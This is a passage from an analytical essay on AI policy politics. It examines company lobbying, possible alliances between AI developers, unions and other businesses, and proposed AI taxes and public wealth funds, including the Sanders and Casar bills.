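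Lobbying reports list the issues and bills a company discussed with officials, but they don't have to include its position or its spending on each bill. A company that lists the FRONTIER Act may have supported it, opposed it or asked for one amendment. Much of the money has nothing to do with safety. OpenAI's second-quarter topics, for example, included copyright, cloud computing and privacy. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* quotes Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute as saying that the companies were lobbying for government support for their industry as much as against regulation.

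The federal reports also leave out lobbying in state capitals, where all the American frontier safety laws have passed, and gifts to think tanks and super PACs. The Brockmans' $25 million is about eleven times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. Leading the Future's own spending is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges this breaks federal disclosure rules.

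### Employees and safety groups

The spending reveals a split among employers, but a cross-class alliance also needs workers on one side of it.

AI companies' nearest potential allies are their own employees. More than 1,100 of them had signed *Pacing the Frontier* when it appeared on July 28, 2026. They asked the U.S. government to back an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei first called for a slowdown about six weeks later, so on this issue the employees were ahead of most of their bosses.

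Many of these employees own shares in their companies that could lose value in a slowdown, so their signatures are fairly good evidence that they are worried. But unlike workers in the New Deal alliances, these employees were not bargaining over pay, benefits or job security. They share a fear with some executives, and would want the same law if they were executives.

Safety groups, which want binding standards and independent audits, can give a company's proposals credibility, much as Baptists did for bootleggers in Bruce Yandle's account of Sunday liquor laws. They can also take that credibility away, as they did when Anthropic's draft bill leaked. Public First Action connects safety groups and Anthropic financially. However, the groups have few members and can't deliver votes as a union federation can.

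### What unions want

American unions have mostly asked for rules on how employers use AI. In 2025 the California Labor Federation sponsored a bill, nicknamed the No Robo Bosses Act, that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people. Governor Newsom vetoed it. The Teamsters have campaigned for laws requiring human drivers in heavy self-driving trucks. These rules would apply to the businesses that buy AI, and might somewhat reduce developers' sales.

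Unions and Anthropic have sometimes taken the same side. Anthropic and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, both opposed the 2025 ban on state AI laws. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, which Anthropic had cautiously supported. There is little sign that the unions and Anthropic offered each other anything in return for support.

Some AI companies have formal partnerships with labor groups. In December 2023 Microsoft and the AFL-CIO agreed to share information about AI, bring workers' views into its development and promote policies on technology skills. Microsoft also accepted a framework for staying neutral when workers organize. In July 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to help fund a $23 million AI training academy run by the American Federation of Teachers. Neither partnership commits a developer to support a binding safety law, and the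 academy also introduces teachers to the companies' products.

The entertainment industry comes closer to a real cross-class alliance. Record companies and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA have both endorsed the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that would let people sue over unauthorized digital copies of their voice or likeness. Performers would gain control over imitations of themselves, record companies would protect their artists' value, and companies that sell cloning tools would lose business. The Recording Industry Association of America spent more than $1 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. But the employers leading this alliance are mostly businesses that AI threatens. OpenAI has also endorsed the bill, though it covers only a small part of what OpenAI sells.

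Unions also disagree among themselves. Construction unions want the jobs that come with data centers, which puts them closer to the companies building those centers than to unions whose members fear automation. Leading the Future set up a separate super PAC for candidates who support data centers. In November, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reported.

### Businesses that buy AI, chipmakers and investors

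A bank that uses a model to answer customers would like the developer to pay if the model leaks customer data. Businesses that buy AI could therefore join unions in supporting liability for developers. But they would oppose unions on a bill like the No Robo Bosses Act, which would restrict how they use the software. Developers' interests are opposite to those of these businesses in both disputes, at least if a workplace rule wouldn't reduce their sales much. A lasting coalition of developers, unions and business customers is therefore unlikely.

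Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz seem the most likely employers to lose from a law that slowed AI development. Nvidia might sell fewer chips, and the export controls that Anthropic wants would close off some of its foreign market. Andreessen Horowitz invests in many AI start-ups, including some that build on open models, so broad restrictions would hurt it more than one developer's failure. Other investors own shares in several leading labs and could gain if a law made the race less dangerous, so investors have no single position.

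### How far the likeness goes

Anthropic is in a similar position to the cannery that already paid for pensions. It already pays for safety tests and embedded evaluators and accepts delays, and a law would make its competitors do the same. Other employers are spending heavily to prevent such laws, as the theory of cross-class alliances would predict.

A safety law would benefit workers by reducing disasters, but no more than it would benefit everyone else, so unions have no special reason to fight for Anthropic's bill. Employers in the 1930s needed the workers whose pensions and wages they were arguing about, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI sell a product that can replace workers, and much of their expected revenue depends on replacing them. A union that joined them would be helping companies whose success might put its members out of work.

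Swenson, unlike Korpi, would not be troubled by the missing alliance, since he expected employers to start supporting a law after it passed. That could still happen with AI. If a federal law required both audits and limits on automated firing, for example, developers and unions might defend it together against repeal. To win unions over before a vote, a developer would probably have to accept limits on how employers can use its products, or offer workers a share of the money.

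## Support for redistribution: taxes on AI and public ownership

Workers could get a share of the money from AI through taxes on AI companies or public ownership of their stock. Amodei and Altman have both said that governments may need to do something like this. There are at least five ways to do it, and an executive who supports one might oppose another.

| Instrument | What the government charges for | Who pays | How to avoid it |
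|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tax | Processing power used to train or run AI | Data center operators | Build data centers abroad |
| Token tax | Text that models process | Developers, who may pass the cost on to customers | Underreport tokens, or run an open model privately |
| Revenue levy | Sales of AI services | Developers, who may pass the cost on | Bundle AI with other products and assign it little of the price |
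| Higher capital taxes | Profits, and gains from selling shares | Profitable companies and investors | Shift profits abroad, or hold on to the shares |
| Public wealth fund | Shares in AI companies | Existing shareholders if the company gives up shares, taxpayers if the government buys them | Move the company abroad, or split off its AI business |

### Taxing AI like labor

Supporters of new AI taxes often argue that the current tax system favors machines over people. American employers pay a payroll tax of 7.65 percent on most wages but no such tax on software. A worker who earns $50,000 costs an employer $53,825. If an AI service can do the same work for $51,000, the employer saves $2,825 by replacing the worker, even though the service costs more than the worker's wage. A 7.65 percent tax on the service would raise its price to about $54,900, and the employer would keep the worker, but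 a 3 percent tax would not save the job because the service would still cost only $52,530.

Economists call a tax system neutral when it doesn't influence choices like this one. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson suggested that fixing the imbalance in existing taxes could work better than a new tax on computing, according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026). Congress could do that by cutting payroll taxes, but it would then have to replace a lot of revenue. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) cites official estimates that payroll taxes will raise $1.8 trillion in 2026 and corporate taxes only $404 billion.

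Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for a token tax partly because AI could shrink that payroll revenue. They cite a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labor can raise, as a share of the economy:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital owners, and ε measures how strongly taxable labor income responds to taxes. If ε is 1, labor taxes can raise at most 37.5 percent of the economy when capital owners receive 40 percent of income, but only 16.7 percent when they receive 80 percent.

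Meghan Ostertag of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, doubts that anything like this will happen. Ostertag (2026), in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, points out that economic growth enlarges the tax base. Labor's share of income, now about 57 percent, would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined, and over the past 73 years it has fallen by about 0.1 percent a year. This is a good reason not to expect a budget crisis soon. It is less reassuring about a technology that might replace most kinds of work, because no such technology existed during those 73 years. Ostertag's estimate that at most 8 percent of jobs are at high risk of automation dates from 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released.

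The objection about productivity is stronger. A tax on all computing would raise the cost of drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection as well as the cost of replacing clerks. Irwin and colleagues would avoid much of this harm by taxing only final consumption, so that businesses buying AI for their own operations would pay nothing. But an employer who replaced accountants with AI would also pay nothing, so the tax would no longer make the system neutral. Tom Steyer, who ran for governor of California, proposed the reverse, a token tax on large-scale corporate use that would spare consumers. A tax has to fall on businesses to do much to discourage automation, and it will then also slow some useful work.

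Ostertag also warns that a compute tax would push investment abroad, and notes that AI firms are already looking at Brazil and Mexico for data centers. This is persuasive for a tax on the machines themselves, but a token tax charged where the customer is would be harder to escape, because an American customer's tokens would be taxed the same whether the data center was in Texas or Brazil. A small country that tried this might face tariff threats from the United States, which has made them against countries that taxed its digital companies in a similar way.

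### Counting tokens

Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, argues in The American Prospect that developers already count tokens to bill their largest customers. Most of the information a tax collector would need therefore exists. The government could calculate a tax on a percentage of the price mostly from ordinary sales records, but it would need the token count to charge a fraction of a cent per token, as Steyer proposed. Different models divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the number also varies by language.

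A developer could cheat by underreporting tokens, secretly using a cheaper model than it declares, or hiding the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. Irwin and colleagues propose a three-stage audit. The cloud company whose machines run the model would first compare its own logs with the developer's figures. If the cloud company could not verify them, the developer would pay a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, an idea borrowed from Norway's taxes on oil. As a last resort, auditors would get access to the inner workings of the model. The researchers concede that the first two stages are still unsolved problems, so for now an audit would need the third. Google would be especially awkward to audit because it runs its own models on its own cloud, so it would be checking its own figures in the first stage.

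Nobody has a good way to tax a business that runs an open model on its own servers. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international registry of advanced chips, which would take years to build. Until then, a token tax would fall mainly on closed models and give customers a reason to switch to open ones. The tax would probably hurt Anthropic and OpenAI, whereas most accusations of regulatory capture assume that new rules would help them against publishers of open weights.

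A compute tax is easier to audit, but it follows the value of AI less closely. If better software halves the computing needed to write a web page, the tax on the page halves too, although the page replaces just as much human work. A fixed charge per token would stay the same. Irwin and colleagues say this of their token tax too, but they propose a percentage of the price, which would probably also fall.

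A levy on AI revenue avoids the counting, but companies could lower their tax by bundling AI with other products. Microsoft could sell office software with an AI assistant for $30 a month and tell the tax authority that the assistant accounted for $3. Anthropic sells little except AI, so it couldn't do the same.

### What the companies have proposed

Amodei made the most specific offer early. He suggested a "token tax" in a May 2025 interview with Axios, according to *UBI* (2025), a blog post from the same day. Despite the name, it would be a 3 percent levy on revenue from model use, which the government would redistribute. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that he admitted the tax was against his economic interest but called it a "reasonable solution to the problem."

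Anthropic has since become less specific. Its *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (October 2025) said that taxes on computing and tokens "deserve serious study," even though they would reduce the company's revenue, but cautioned that the ideas were not necessarily company policy. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that a basic income could draw on taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor. In the economic framework published with the essay, Anthropic (2026) considers new taxes only if unemployment rises above its historical peaks, and says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" even for that case. It lists possible levies on tokens, computing or revenue, alongside consumption taxes that everyone would pay.

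American unemployment was 4.3 percent that month, so the headline of Huamani (2026), *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs*, was too generous. The government would fund most of what Anthropic wanted for normal times, including wage insurance. Anthropic also wanted Americans to have investment accounts that could hold shares in AI companies, but it didn't explain whether the companies would donate or sell those shares.

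OpenAI published its proposals in a 13-page paper in April 2026. *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess* (Angelo, 2026) quotes the paper's suggestion that governments "could" rely more on taxes on top earners' capital gains, on corporate income and on "sustained AI-driven returns," and could explore taxes related to automated labor. These taxes would cost OpenAI little at first, because a company that makes no profit pays little or no corporate income tax, and an investor owes no capital gains tax until selling. Most of the money would come from other companies and their shareholders. Congress was also unlikely to pass the proposals. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin said of raising capital gains taxes, "We've been through that thicket a million times."

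The paper also proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. According to The Decoder, the fund would invest in AI companies and the wider economy. How much existing owners would lose depends on how the fund gets its shares. Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion issues enough new shares to give the fund half the company. If the fund pays nothing, the existing owners' stake falls to $500 billion. If the government pays $1 trillion for the new shares, the company is worth $2 trillion, and the existing owners' half is still worth $1 trillion. Fortune (2026) suspected that talk of public stakes might be a prelude to such a purchase, in "massively unprofitable" companies that were preparing to sell shares. Altman called the paper a starting point, not a prescription, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

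Altman's views have shifted from cash to ownership. He long campaigned for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, and backed an experiment that gave more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month. TechSpot reported that he later thought "universal basic compute," a share of AI's processing power, might take its place. On April 30, 2026, he told The Atlantic's chief executive that he no longer believed in basic income as strongly, according to Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. He now preferred "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else." The change is defensible, because a fixed payment would not rise as AI companies grew richer, but it also suits OpenAI, which is short of profits and has valuable stock.

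Elon Musk has called for a "universal HIGH INCOME" that the federal government would pay to people who lose their jobs to AI. In the statement quoted in Sanders's bill, he didn't name a tax or say who would pay it. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said the company would pay a 10 percent tax on its use of AI tokens.

| Who | Proposal | Rate | Who would pay | How far it has gone |
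|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, May 2025 | Levy on revenue from models | 3 percent | AI companies | Interview |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Higher taxes on capital, and a public wealth fund | None | Investors and profitable companies; unclear for the fund | Discussion paper, and private talks with officials about a public stake |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | New taxes after extreme job losses | None | AI companies, investors or consumers | List of options to study |
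| Musk | Universal high income | None | The federal government, from an unnamed source | Public statement |
| Weinberg | Token tax | 10 percent | Users of AI, including DuckDuckGo | Public statement |

Weinberg's rate is the highest, but it would apply only to spending on tokens. A search company with $100 million in sales that spent $1 million on tokens would pay $100,000, or 0.1 percent of its sales. Amodei's levy would take 3 percent of Anthropic's revenue from nearly everything it sells.

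### The bills in Congress

In May 2026 Congress had no formal AI tax bill. Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026) reported that Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, was planning a tax on AI companies' revenue to pay for retraining. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona wanted the companies to contribute to a fund for workers and had discussed it with several of them, but he hadn't decided whether the contribution would be a tax. By September, two detailed bills had appeared. Two more Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren, had proposed taxes. Warren's would depend partly on data centers' energy use, which makes it a kind of compute tax. Electricity is easy to meter, but a company could lower its tax by building abroad or buying more efficient chips.

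The most drastic plan came from Senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18. It would require any company with more than $200 million a year in AI sales to issue new shares to a public fund until the fund owned half the company. This is called a one-time tax, but it would apply again whenever the company created more shares, so a lab that gave an engineer 100 new shares would have to give the fund another 100. Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares and appoint directors, who could legally put workers' welfare and public safety ahead of profit.

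Sanders anticipated some ways companies might avoid the tax. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes rules against moving offshore. *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* (Leddy) reports that companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate their AI operations. Separating them may be impossible for a company like Microsoft, which puts AI into most of its products. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* reports that the bill also covers data centers, chips and robots, so the government could end up owning half of much of the technology industry. Many of the shareholders whose stakes would be diluted are pension funds and ordinary savers.

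Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced the second bill, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), on August 6. A developer would pay 2 percent of the market value of the tokens it processes or 3 percent of its AI revenue, whichever is more. Both rates would rise with unemployment, and the money would create jobs in areas such as housing and child care. The bill exempts some research and nonprofit uses, according to PRIA's summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*.

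A developer would owe the larger of the two measures, so each covers cases the other misses. A developer with $10 billion in AI revenue would owe $300 million under the revenue measure. If it processed tokens worth $12 billion, the token measure would come to only $240 million, and it would still owe $300 million. If it gave away so much free service that its tokens were worth $20 billion, it would owe $400 million under the token measure. The revenue measure also counts certain sales to affiliated companies, which makes it harder to hide income in a subsidiary. For open models, the business that deploys the model would pay if it used the model to cut its workforce costs. This would cover some self-hosted models, but a tax inspector would have to determine why a company had laid people off.

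Altman's response to Sanders's plan would not help it pass. He requested a meeting in June and reportedly told Sanders that he could not support the 50 percent figure but would help promote the general idea, according to Tech Brew's *The people’s chatbot*. Sanders dismissed a voluntary offer of "5 per cent of our profits" as an attempt to buy off the public, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders’ AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026), and a company that is losing money would pay nothing under such an offer.

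When Osmonbekov asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether they supported the proposed taxes or public ownership, neither answered. The silence is awkward for Anthropic because the Casar bill would initially tax revenue at 3 percent, the rate Amodei had called reasonable. Anthropic could have endorsed that rate and objected to the rest of the bill. It might dislike the automatic increases, the token measure or the jobs program, and not answering a reporter isn't the same as refusing support. The company was also preparing to sell shares, which usually makes executives careful about what they say, but Amodei still published a long essay that month asking the government to slow his industry down.

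Sanders overstated the companies' support. His bill lists Anthropic among the industry leaders who want a sovereign wealth fund and quotes its October 2025 post as a proposal. But Anthropic described other people's ideas in that post and said that none of them was a definitive recommendation. Vague support can be useful to both sides, since a company gets credit for generosity and a senator can claim an endorsement.

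### How much money is at stake

A 3 percent levy on $100 billion of AI revenue would raise $3 billion a year, or about $9 for each of the roughly 340 million people in the United States. Paying everyone $1,000 at the same rate would take more than $11 trillion of revenue. Amodei's proposal would do very little for displaced workers unless the industry became many times larger. Supporters see this dependence on the industry's size as an advantage. In *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a release from Casar's office, Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, argues that the tax will raise little if the predictions of mass job losses are wrong and a lot if they are right.

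Sanders's fund would be much larger. His office values it at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Paying out 5 percent a year would distribute $350 billion, or about $1,030 per person. But the bill only authorizes Congress to spend that much, and lists health care, education and housing as other uses for the money. If Congress spent half of the $350 billion on health care, the payment would fall to about $515 per person.

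The source of the $350 billion is also unclear. Sanders told reporters that the fund would rely on dividends and not sell its shares, but he acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit. Because the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for it to receive $350 billion. For years, the payments could be far smaller than promised, even if the shares kept their value.

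If the payments did arrive, they could make safety regulation harder. A law that slowed AI development and cut dividends by 20 percent would cost each American about $206 a year, and voters would complain to politicians. The companies' structural power would grow because voters would also fear losing income. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that the government can't be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns. Sanders answers that the commission could use its votes to stop dangerous projects. It might, but those votes would put the public's payments at risk.

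### Gifts and credits

Some of what the companies offer is voluntary giving rather than redistribution by law. In June 2026 Anthropic pledged $200 million for research on economic policy and $150 million for a fellowship program, a total of about $1 per American. A 3 percent levy on sales would cost a company with $12 billion in sales about that much every year. Anthropic also chooses what its gifts pay for, and it can stop giving. The research may still be valuable, since legislators know little about which redistribution programs work.

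Credits for free or cheap AI would leave the companies with even more control. A company may spend only $40 to honor a $100 credit, and the recipient can't use the credit to pay rent. The company also sets the prices, so it can reduce what the credit buys. Weeks warns in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* that such schemes could make people dependent on corporations instead of public programs. Altman's idea of ownership "in compute" could avoid some of these problems if a law gave people computing power they could sell to anyone, but without such a law it would be closer to company-issued credits.

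### Why support for safety rules may not extend to taxes

Anthropic drafted a complete bill on AI safety and gave $40 million to a group that campaigns for regulation. On taxes, it has offered only a framework without a rate and a promise to "pay our fair share." Some of the difference is reasonable, because its models could already attack computer networks in 2026, while mass unemployment was still a forecast. But Anthropic also has more incentive to support a safety law, which could protect it from a rival's accident, than a tax, which would only cost it money.

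A company might still accept a tax to avoid a worse one. If a levy would reduce its value by $30 billion, and Congress might otherwise take shares worth $500 billion, the levy is the better deal once the chance of the larger loss passes 6 percent, provided that paying the levy removes the danger. Amodei made this argument in January 2026, when he told the world's billionaires that if they did not support a good version of a tax, they would "inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob," according to Fortune (2026). This is an appeal to accommodation, but he was trying to persuade others, so it may not reveal his own reasons.

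By June, the threat was more than rhetoric. President Trump was talking about giving the public "pieces" of the companies. David Sacks called Sanders's plan confiscation but acknowledged that the idea resonated even with conservatives (Ma, 2026).

However, the timing of Anthropic's statements doesn't fit accommodation very well, because a company that only wanted to avoid something worse should have become more specific as the bills appeared. A year before Congress had any AI tax bill, Amodei named a figure of 3 percent. Anthropic named no figure once there were two bills. Amodei's early remark is some evidence that he thinks a tax would be fair, because nobody was pressing him for one. But it also carried little risk, since nothing was likely to come of it. Anthropic's behavior is much like that of a company that accepts the principle of a tax but hopes to put off paying it.

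Altman's record is different because he lobbied for what he wanted. He had been privately suggesting a government stake to Trump administration officials well before Sanders announced his plan. His private and public positions matched, and he adopted them without facing an obvious threat, so he probably wants some form of public ownership. But a government that owned part of OpenAI would also have a reason to protect it from competitors and strict regulators. Tech Policy Press points out that OpenAI's April paper combined its ideas for sharing wealth with requests for energy subsidies and lighter regulation.

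### Comparison with social insurance

Few of the conditions that eventually led American employers to accept Social Security exist for AI taxes. Some employers already paid pensions, but AI developers don't support the people their products replace, so a tax would be a new cost for all of them. The Democrats' victory in November 2026 resembles the political defeats that employers suffered in the 1930s, but there is no sign yet of mass unemployment.

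Sanders may be making a smaller levy look moderate, as Francis Townsend's pension plan did for Social Security. A 3 percent levy is easier to accept than losing half a company. A federal levy would also cover every American competitor, and developers could pass much of it on to customers, though less if customers could switch to untaxed open models.

The labor half of a cross-class alliance is already in place, since the American Federation of Teachers and AFSCME, a large union of public employees, support Casar's bill. Casar's office listed no AI company among the supporters, although OpenAI and Anthropic help pay for the teachers' union's AI academy. If either company endorsed the bill's 3 percent rate, it would help that alliance more than its funding for the academy has.

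Ownership is likely to remain the harder issue. Swedish employers tolerated generous social insurance but marched against union-controlled funds that would buy their shares. Altman has accepted a public stake in principle, but Sanders wants one that gives the public "the ability to stand up and say no." A fund with nonvoting shares would give people the same dividends without that power. Congress could offer such a fund to find out whether the companies object more to losing money or control.
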